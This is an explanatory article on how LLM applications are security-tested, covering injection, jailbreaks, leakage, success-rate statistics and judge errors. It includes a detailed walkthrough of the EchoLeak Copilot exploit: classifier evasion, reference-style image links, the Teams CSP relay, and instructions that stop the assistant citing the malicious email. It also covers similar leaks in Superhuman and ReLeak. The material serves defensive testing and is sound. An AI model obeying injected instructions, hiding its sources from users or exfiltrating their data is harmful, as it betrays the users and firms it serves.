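# How applications built on large language models are tested for security

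## What an LLM application exposes to attack, and how a test is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. An LLM application, such as a bank's customer chatbot or an office assistant that searches company files, combines such a model with instructions, data sources, tools and filters. Companies test these applications for security because the model acts on text from many sources, and some of that text may come from an attacker who wants the application to give away data or act against its user.

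An LLM application often gives different outputs for the same input, whereas ordinary software testing assumes the output will be the same. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attack may fail on the first try and work on the second. Behaviour can also change without any change to the product's code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the model's supplier may release a new version, or someone may update the documents that the product searches. Testers therefore get a rate that holds only for one configuration on one date, and much of the dispute over such tests is about what the rate counts.

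### One question through a company's assistant

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) illustrates its taxonomy of attacks on AI with a financial assistant. A user has asked for the net income of a company called ACME and now wants its operating cash flow. The assistant looks up two documents, an earnings announcement and a set of quarterly results, and answers from them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Suppose an investment firm runs this assistant for its staff.

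The developer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In NIST's example, the developer instructs the model to be a helpful and concise financial assistant. In a real product, the system prompt may also contain business rules that the firm would rather keep private. The employee writes the question. Anyone with a login can submit one to an internal tool, and a public chatbot is open to anyone.

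A component called the retriever then searches an index of documents and returns the passages that best match the question. Many people can write these documents. ACME's press office wrote the earnings announcement, colleagues edit the wiki and upload files to the shared drive, customers comment on support tickets, and strangers write the web pages that a crawler collects. *AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends that testers plant their text through these routes, since a real attacker would have the same access.

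Which documents the model receives depends on whose permissions the retriever applies. If the index holds the board's papers and the retriever does not check who is asking, a question from any employee can bring those papers into the model's context. OWASP counts this as a failed test even if the model then does not use the retrieved passage, because the data has already left the protection of the access rules.

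The application's code joins the system prompt, the conversation and the retrieved passages into one text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model may answer at once or ask to use a tool, for example to query a database or send an email. The code runs the tool and adds the result to the context. If the tool fetched an email, the email's sender has written part of what the model reads. Tools also let the model act, so an assistant that can send messages can send them to the wrong person.

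An output filter usually checks the model's answers before the employee sees them and blocks those that break some rule. The filter may be a simple program or a second model. Displaying an answer that passes can still leak private data. The browser may load an image from a web address in the answer, and any private data included in that address reaches the server's owner. NIST lists image rendering among the ways attackers may extract data.

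### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, why this remedy does not work for LLMs. An LLM receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to rank some instructions above others, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction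 between instructions and data.

David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can get to use its privileges for them. He doubts that developers will ever fully prevent this. A practical way to estimate the possible damage is therefore to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and ask what the worst outcome would be.

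Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally separate text by its source. Current models receive tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal state. They used identical passages under different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then tagged a whole short conversation about gardening as user text, the style of the writing outweighed the tag. For the parts written like the model's reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's reasoning and 2% that it was user text.

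Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an LLM application that carries out tasks with tools) send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. The gardening result comes from one fairly small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models.

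In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, however, a standard injection hidden in a web page worked against most models in only 0 to 2% of runs. They suspect that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but were no better at identifying the source of a piece of text. If they are right, a test built from well-known attacks will make the product look more secure than it is.

### Injection, jailbreak and leakage

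Direct prompt injection is text typed by a user that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the injected instructions are in a document, email, web page or tool result that the application later reads. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may comply, even though the candidate never had access to the system.

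A direct attacker needs to be able to send queries to the application, while an indirect attacker needs control over something it will read. Typing into the chat box of a RAG assistant therefore tests only the direct attack. NIST notes that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the user, who asked an innocent question.

In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to break its safety rules, for example by writing instructions for a crime it would normally refuse to discuss. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injection, and people often use the terms interchangeably, but either can happen without the other. If a user gets a financial assistant to write limericks, the assistant has departed from its developer's instructions but broken no safety rule. The distinction matters below because much of the research on scoring attacks concerns jailbreaks.

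Leakage is the disclosure of data, retrieved documents or hidden instructions to someone not entitled to them. It is an outcome that injection can cause, but sometimes a plain request is enough. NIST observes that users can ask for database rows or the text of a PDF and get them word for word, even when the developer meant the model only to summarise them. It also cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

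### What a test suite, a red team and a penetration test can find

An adversarial test suite is a fixed, repeatable set of attacks with a rule for deciding whether each succeeded. Because the attacks stay the same, testers can compare two products, or one product before and after an update. For the investment firm, a suite would show if last year's injection started working again after the supplier changed the model, but it would not find attacks missing from the set.

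In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and search for failures without a fixed list of attacks. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes the method as flexible because testers who notice a weak spot can investigate it further. For example, a red team might discover that a firm's assistant gives extra weight to any document whose author field names the finance director, and that anyone can fill in that field. Results from different exercises are hard to compare because each product is tested with different attacks.

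A penetration test is an authorised attack on the whole deployed system, including accounts, interfaces and network. It is likely to find more ordinary flaws than prompt testing does, but possibly more serious ones, such as a document index that answers requests from any machine in the office. An attacker could exploit that flaw without a carefully worded prompt or a language model. OWASP holds that many RAG failures lie in the pipeline and its configuration, where testers who only write prompts will miss them. It recommends bypassing the model by querying the index directly under different users' credentials and sending forged tool requests straight to the access controls.

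In practice the three run together. OWASP itself includes attacks on the model's reasoning in what it calls a penetration test of an agent. More useful than the labels is its advice about the route. Testers should send attacks through the same interface, filters, tools and permissions as in production. They should also plant documents through the real upload process, check that the retriever finds them, and only then see whether the model obeys. A result on the bare model can mislead in either direction, as the filters may stop an attack that worked on the model alone, while the tools may turn a harmless lapse into a data leak. (Scores of answer quality such as the RAG Triad, which rates how well question, retrieved text and answer fit together, come from ordinary questions and do not in themselves test for any of this.)

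### What an attack success rate counts

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieved the goal. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether they count attempts or scenarios.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the scenario as its unit. In each scenario, an agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing an injection while working on it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. This definition does not specify how many tries the attacker gets at each scenario.

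*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison between attacks. It re-examines a jailbreak study that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an established rival. The study generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and counted a success if any of them worked, but generated only one response per request with the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack technique, 50 times each to a Llama 2 model with its randomness set high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak methods' apparent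 effectiveness seems to have come from repeated tries.

A test also needs a way to decide whether an attack worked. For many injection and leakage tests, a program can check this exactly, for example by detecting whether an email went to the attacker's address or whether a marker string planted in a confidential file appeared in the answer. Such checks are inexpensive and consistent, but a string search will miss a paraphrase. Human reviewers can handle open-ended cases, such as whether an answer amounts to harmful advice, but they are slow, and Ofcom warns that inexperienced ones miss things. The common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output.

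A judge makes two kinds of error, and their effect on the score is simple to write down. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. The expected measured rate is then

t × a + f × (1 − a).

If 2% of attacks on a product succeed, and a judge correctly labels 95% of the successful attacks and 95% of the failed ones, the measured success rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.8%. Most of that is failed attacks that the judge counted as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them, so it scores one at 46% and the other at 60%.

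*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 model outputs. When the three general-purpose LLM judges labelled an attack successful, they were right 81 to 94% of the time, but they detected between 6% and 65% of the real successes. If half of all attacks worked, the judge that detected the fewest successes would report a success rate of 3 or 4%, and the one that detected the most would report 35 to 40%. A classifier trained specially for the job overcounted successes instead. It detected 97% of them, but about one in six of the successes it reported was false.

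*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for automated judges. Of 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful, human raters agreed about 1,437. On a balanced selection from this set, four other judges did on average only slightly better than chance. These figures do not describe judges in general, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to score, and some of the attacks generated thousands of responses per request, giving the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. They do suggest that an attack that tries many times and needs only one favourable verdict will pick out responses that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

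All of this evidence concerns harmful content, where scoring depends on interpretation. A tester who can check a mail log is much less likely to misjudge the result, which is a good reason to define the attacker's goal as a concrete event, such as the sending of an email, wherever possible.

Testers should report the share of harmless requests that the defences wrongly block alongside the attack success rate, because a filter that blocks every message reduces attack success to zero but makes the product useless. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, using a banking chatbot as its example. A filter that wrongly blocks just 1% of harmless questions would still turn away 1,000 a day if the application received 100,000.

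An average success rate can also hide how severe the attacks were. CAISI reported an average of 57% over five attacker tasks, which included sending an innocuous email to a stranger and emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and leaving a ransom note. The second kind of attack succeeds less often but does more harm, so a firm has reason to worry about it at least as much.

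### Fifty attempts, and three hundred clean tests

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 50 attempts (k), the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A success rate that looks tolerable for one attempt is therefore poor protection against someone who can keep trying.

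Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Scenarios differ in difficulty. If the 2% is an average over fifty scenarios, and the attack always works in one and never in the other forty-nine, then trying each scenario fifty times still gives a success rate of 2%. CAISI's results show a milder version of this effect. When it ran each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Success varied widely by task, probably because some attacks had almost no chance of working however often CAISI repeated them.

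Human attackers learn from a failed attempt and change the next one, so the fiftieth may have a much better chance of succeeding than the first. The defender can learn from failed attempts too. David C advises logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining an attack will tend to produce them. A firm that locks the account after ten suspicious messages stops the attacker before the fiftieth attempt.

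The second calculation applies when no attack succeeds. Suppose testers run 300 independent attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no successes. Even a 1% rate may be too high. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries.

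The bound weakens further if the tests were less independent than they looked. Running thirty attacks ten times each gives little more information than thirty tests if each attack tends to have the same result every time. The bound also weakens if an LLM judge scored the tests and missed some successes. If the judge detects only 65% of real successes, finding none in 300 tests gives a bound of about 1.5%.

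Most importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do, and CAISI has measured this gap. Against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

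## The EchoLeak data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI products, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could steal a company's data by sending one of its employees an email, and the employee did not have to open it or click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot.

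Copilot is a RAG application that searches an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, along with the company's internal sites. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email them, so an outsider can write text that the model will read.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it needs no action from the victim. The victim of EchoLeak still had to use Copilot, because the email reached the model only when a question caused the retriever to fetch it, but an ordinary question about work was enough.

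### How the email reached the model

The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Many retrievers convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email on one topic would therefore come up only for questions on that topic. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the research team describes solving this by writing a long email in many sections, expecting Copilot to index each section separately. Every section opened with a different workplace subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions.

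Microsoft does not publish the design of Copilot's retriever, so the team was partly guessing. Ravia reports that Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics but doesn't give a figure for how often, so EchoLeak has no reported attack success rate. The researchers showed that the attack could work, which is enough for a vulnerability report but is little help in estimating how many emails a real attacker would have needed.

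No protection failed at this stage, since Copilot is supposed to read the user's mail. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the case from public sources in *EchoLeak*. They argue that Copilot should not use mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, and should draw on it only when the user explicitly asks. That would have made the attack much harder, though Copilot would presumably still have read the attacker's email if an employee had asked for a summary of the day's mail.

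Before retrieved text reached the model, it had to pass a classifier that Microsoft calls XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), which was meant to block text containing instructions for the model. The researchers got past it by writing the email as though its instructions were for the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia attributes the failure partly to training data, because real examples of injections are scarce while an attacker can choose any subject, tone or language. More data may not solve another problem. Colleagues and customers send each other instructions all day, so a classifier that blocked every email asking someone to collect some files would make Copilot useless for mail.

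### How the data left

Once the email was in the context, its instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot's permission checks did not prevent this, because the employee was allowed to see the data. Ravia says the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the retrieved files and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The context contains much less than everything the employee could open, but it is likely to include whatever the employee was working on.

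The address then had to get from the model's answer to the attacker. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and an output filter removed links to outside websites before the user could click on them. However, the filter caught only links in the usual form, where the address comes directly after the link's text. It missed reference-style links, which put the address on a separate line. The researchers used such a link to build a working attack, but the employee still had to click on it.

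They removed the need for a click by having the model produce an image instead of a link. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, so it sends any data in the image's address without a click. The filter missed reference-style images, as it had missed the links.

Microsoft had a further protection against this, a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the domains from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. The list did include many of Microsoft's own domains, and the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image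 from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the data in it.

Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, so an employee might have noticed a strange email among the sources. The researchers wrote in their email that, for compliance reasons, nobody should refer to it, and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

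### Severity, repair and exploitation

Microsoft published the vulnerability on 11 June 2025 with a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a high loss of confidentiality and an attack that works over the network, with no account needed and no action by the user. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a lower score of 7.5 for the same flaw. The ratings for ease of attack are the same in both, but the higher score is also based on the assumptions that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker can alter some data. Neither score measures how often the attack succeeds.

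The repair took about five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman was very slow for such a flaw. He said Microsoft had needed time to bring in the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, then found more problems in May. The final fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from content arriving from outside, and that Microsoft added options to exclude outside messages from some answers.

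Microsoft stated in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that nobody had exploited the flaw. Aim knew of no victims either. Microsoft's statement is reasonably good evidence because the company runs the service and can examine its traffic, but outsiders cannot verify it. The lack of customer complaints adds little evidence, because the attack was designed so that victims would not notice it.

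EchoLeak was therefore a real flaw in a commercial product, but there are no reports of anyone except researchers using it. It was also less novel than some descriptions suggest. Willison (2025), in a note on Ravia's post, called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only very limited data.

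### Which tests could have found it

The table compares three kinds of test. In a chat-only scan, a program types attacks into the chat box and reads the replies. A component test examines one part, such as a filter, by itself. An end-to-end penetration test starts with an email from outside and checks whether data arrives at a server the testers control. The entries are inferences from how the attack worked, because nobody ran these tests on the vulnerable version to compare them.

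| Link in the chain | Chat-only scan | Component test | End-to-end penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email enters retrieval | No | Yes, if testers plant outside mail in the index | Yes |
| Email passes the injection classifier | No | Only if the test set has instructions addressed to people | Only if testers rewrite emails that the classifier blocks |
| Model writes private data into a web address | In part: the model may do it for a user, who is entitled to the data | Yes, with the instructions placed directly in the context | Yes |
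| Reference-style link or image passes the output filter | Only if a prompt happens to ask for that format | Yes, by trying every form that Markdown allows | Yes, if testers try other formats after the usual one fails |
| Browser sends the data out through Teams | No, unless the scan displays replies in a real browser | Only if someone checks what each allowed domain can fetch | Yes, if testers search the allowed domains for a relay |

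A chat-only scan does worst because it types its prompts as a legitimate user, and Copilot is meant to show that user their own data. Even if an answer contained the dangerous image, a scanner that reads only text would never load it, so no data would leave and the scan would probably record the reply as harmless.

Component testing works well for the output filter, because Markdown has a limited number of ways to write a link and a short program could have run all of them through the filter. Such a test needs no language model and gives the same result every time. The injection classifier is much harder to test, since there is no complete list of ways to phrase a request. Testing it with well-known injections would have revealed little about how it handles an email written to a person, because most of those injections address the model openly.

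Even so, people who tested each part separately might not have recognized how serious their findings were. A missed link format is a small bug as long as the user still has to click the link and the browser still blocks images from unknown servers. A reviewer of the content policy would see a list of mostly Microsoft domains. An engineer on the Teams service would see a feature that fetches outside content, which is presumably what it was built to do. The seriousness came from the combination, so someone had to examine all the parts together to recognize it.

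Adding up component results can also make a product look much safer than it is. Suppose a classifier, a link filter and a content policy each stop 90% of the attacks in their own test sets. If their failures were independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all attacks would get past all three, or one in a thousand. But a link filter is an ordinary program. Once an attacker has found a format that it misses, it will miss that format every time, and the same goes for a permitted domain that relays requests. Those two protections then stop none of the attacker's emails, and the chance of success is one in ten or, if the attacker has also learned to write emails that the classifier passes, considerably more. (The model must still obey, which it may not always do.)

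Of the three tests, only an end-to-end test could have shown the whole leak, but running one does not guarantee finding it. If the testers had sent a single standard injection by email, the classifier would have blocked it, and they might have reported that the defences held. Aim's researchers succeeded because they looked for a way around each block, moving from links to images, then from the attacker's own server to SharePoint, and from SharePoint to Teams. Testers with less time could get some of the same benefit by disabling the classifier, or inserting a hostile answer by hand, to check whether the later protections would hold if the model were already following an attacker's instructions.

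### The same route in Superhuman, and new ones in Copilot

In January 2026 a very similar leak in Superhuman, another company's email application, became public. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how a hidden instruction in an email made the assistant copy the results of an email search into the address of an image. Superhuman also had a content policy that blocked unknown servers, but it allowed Google's document domain. Google Forms runs on that domain and records data submitted through a web address, so the attacker only had to create a form and read the entries. The attack was simpler than EchoLeak in that it needed no relay to a server that the policy blocked.

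According to Willison (2026), the user had asked only for a summary of recent mail, but the attack took content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix. Seven months after EchoLeak became public, a second company had made much the same mistake, though one case is not enough to tell how common such flaws are. Each company's policy listed domains that the company trusted, but security depended on what an outsider could get those domains to do.

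In December 2026 the same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. All three attacks began with an email that got past Microsoft's injection protections, but they sent the data out by different routes. In one, Bing fetched an image whose address contained the data. In another, Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems opened it. The third ran code in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that Microsoft's documentation describes the sandbox as blocking outgoing network traffic. Microsoft patched all three between September and November,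 and Cato knew of no affected customers.

A regression test that replayed the original EchoLeak email would have caught none of these, because each got data out by a different route. A wider check after EchoLeak might have caught the Bing route, since Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

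## How OWASP's guidance came to recommend a groundedness check

OWASP is best known for its free Top 10 lists of security risks. The lists have no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells tests of AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. Many security teams therefore test against them.

OWASP published its first list of security risks for LLM applications in 2023. The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, ranks prompt injection first (OWASP, 2024). Its recommended defences against injection include scoring answers with the RAG Triad, a set of ratings of answer quality. This is a slightly surprising defence against attackers, because developers mostly use such scores to find wrong answers.

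### Seven measures against prompt injection

OWASP doubts that any foolproof way to prevent injection exists, and offers seven measures to reduce its impact:

1. Describe the model's role and limits in the system prompt, and tell it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions.
2. Specify the format of the output, ask for reasoning and sources, and use ordinary code to check the format.
3. Filter inputs and outputs for forbidden content, and score responses with the RAG Triad to identify possibly malicious ones.
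4. Give the model only the access it needs, and handle sensitive functions in code instead of handing them to the model.
5. Require a person's approval for high-risk actions.
6. Keep untrusted content separate and label it clearly.
7. Run regular penetration tests and simulated attacks that treat the model as an untrusted user.

Some of these measures, such as instructions in the system prompt and labels on untrusted text, help only if the model follows them. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage could influence the model more than its label. Restricted access still works when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

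The advice to treat the model as an untrusted user builds on this. Penetration testers often start from the position of a stranger or a dishonest employee, and here they start from the model's. At the investment firm, they would take the assistant's credentials and try everything those credentials allow, such as opening the board's papers or emailing an outside address. They don't need a clever prompt, because the test assumes that an injection has already succeeded. The results are also more conclusive than those of repeated prompting, because a correctly written access rule blocks a forbidden request every time, whereas 300 failed injections show only that similar attacks rarely work.

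### Why low scores might reveal an attack

OWASP covers the RAG Triad in one sentence, naming the three scores and their purpose without explaining why they should work. Context relevance measures how relevant the retrieved text is to the question, groundedness measures how well that text supports the answer's claims, and answer relevance measures how well the answer addresses the question.

The implied reasoning seems to be that an injection pulls the model away from its task. Suppose an employee asks for ACME's operating cash flow, and an instruction planted in a document makes the assistant recommend buying another company's shares. The recommendation does not answer the question and is not supported by the quarterly results, so answer relevance and groundedness should both be low. Context relevance might also be low if the attacker's document has little to do with cash flow.

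However, a low score is at best a sign of a possible attack. Models also give irrelevant or unsupported answers when nobody is attacking them, and an answer that repeats a falsehood from a planted document is still supported by that document. Experiments are needed to show how often the scores catch real attacks, and OWASP cites no measurements for this or any of its other six recommendations. It also sets no threshold for blocking an answer, so developers have to choose one, and a stricter threshold will block more harmless answers.

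The recommendation is based on practitioners' judgement. OWASP compiled the list through brainstorming, votes and feedback from people who secure LLM applications. Many of them had asked for guidance on RAG, and OWASP added an entry on weaknesses in retrieval to the same edition. The advice to use the RAG Triad probably reflects the same interest.

Two months later, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) moved the RAG Triad to misinformation, next to hallucination (a model's confident statement of something false). It listed prompt injection separately, among the security risks. Misinformation is the more natural category for the RAG Triad, since the scores measure whether an answer is relevant and supported, regardless of the cause when it isn't.

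### Four areas to test

The guide divides red teaming into four areas:

- Model evaluation examines the model by itself. In one test, testers give it conflicting instructions and see which it follows.
- Implementation testing covers the controls and data sources around the model, including retrieval. Testers can plant a document in the index and check whether it changes the assistant's answers.
- Infrastructure assessment, which the guide's checklist calls system evaluation, covers the other software that the model connects to. One test is whether some component will run a command that the model has written in its output.
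- Runtime analysis covers the people and other AI systems that work with the product. One test looks for staff who trust the assistant too much. At the investment firm, testers could slip a wrong figure into an answer and see whether anyone checks it.

These areas matter because many serious failures lie outside the model. OWASP mentions exploits of Microsoft Copilot, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly relied on weak search permissions. It also recommends testing how controls at different levels work together. In its example, private data leaks out through an image's web address, which developers can guard against by restricting what the model writes and having the surrounding system clean up web addresses.

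EchoLeak, which Aim Security's researchers found in the month OWASP published the guide, used this same route. The 2025 list had already described a web page whose hidden instructions make a model insert such an image, so the general danger was public before anyone reported the flaw in Copilot. But a tester would not have learned from OWASP's advice about the particular gaps in Copilot's link filter and content policy.

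OWASP describes the guide as a concise list of techniques, without fully worked methods, which leaves testers to decide how much testing is enough. The guide advises repeating each prompt, because one that fails at first may succeed later, and gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. Fifteen attempts are too few to reliably catch a rare failure, since an attack that works 2% of the time has only about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. Testers would need about 150 tries for a 95% chance.

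OWASP is also cautious about automated tools. A model may pass most of a tool's tests and still fail others, and some failures may only mean that the model differs from the kind the tests were written for. People still need to check how the tool labelled the results. OWASP advises testers to retest any weaknesses they find in the bare model on the whole product.

### What 6,639 incidents did to the ranking

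OWASP published a new edition of the list in August 2026, for which it compared practitioners' votes with incident records for the first time. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The community vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

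Prompt injection stayed first, although on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. It probably led the vote by a wide margin, and OWASP presumably averaged some kind of score rather than the two ranks. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 for the vote plus 0.25 × 11 for incidents, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which finished second overall, would have overtaken it with a score of 2 if it was second in both rankings.

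Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the list. The two sources agreed most clearly on excessive agency, in which a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires, and which rose from sixth to third.

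OWASP attributes the low count for injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's argument that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the risk. EchoLeak gives this some support because it took skilled researchers about three months, and fewer people will publish an attack that takes that much work.

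Still, effort alone does not explain the ranking. Companies also work hard to protect confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The defence effect is still possible, because other controls may stop injections that models miss, but Wilson's account makes it harder to attribute the low count to better models.

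The low count of injections could also result from how incidents are recorded. EchoLeak was an injection that led to a disclosure, so a classifier that gave each incident a single category might have filed it under either. Anyone who checks a wrong answer can report it, whereas the victim of an attack like EchoLeak notices nothing, which would help to explain why misinformation is so common in the records and injection is rare. Vulnerability databases also mainly list flaws in released products, so an attack on a firm's in-house assistant might never appear in one.

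Better evidence would be the number of injections that companies block, or a comparison of incident rates between well-defended and poorly defended products. Without it, good defences are only one plausible explanation for the low count. OWASP interprets that count as a sign of good defences, but a high count would have confirmed that injection belongs in first place, so neither result could have counted against the ranking. Controlled tests such as CAISI's are a better reason to take injection seriously.

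The ranks are a poor guide to what a particular firm should test first. Improper output handling, which concerns what other software does with a model's output, fell from fifth to tenth, so a firm that tested its email assistant in order of rank would test for it last. Yet Invicti reports that the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in the output, which is how EchoLeak got data out of Copilot.

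OWASP's category numbers have changed meaning between editions. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 list and is now unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up computing costs. Respan advises testers to record which edition they used and to mark as untested any category they did not reach, so that nobody counts it as a pass.

### Planning for a model that will be fooled

The main advice in the 2026 edition, as Invicti quotes it, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". Developers should assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow the wrong instructions, and limit in advance what it can do and where its output can go. David C's method of estimating the possible damage makes much the same assumption.

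Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still offered some hope of a model that would resist being fooled. Any such hope was faint, because OWASP already doubted that foolproof prevention was possible and recommended restricted access and human approval, so the change is mostly one of emphasis. Hayes supports it because, he argues, developers can make permissions predictable even though the model is not. For example, an attacker who fools an agent with access to only one record can get only that record.

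Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the principle but worries about how companies will apply it. He expects them to add more approval steps, although an agent behaves differently on each run and nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt. That may well help with repeated failures, but an email containing confidential files cannot be called back, so there is a strong case for blocking leaks, at least, before they happen.

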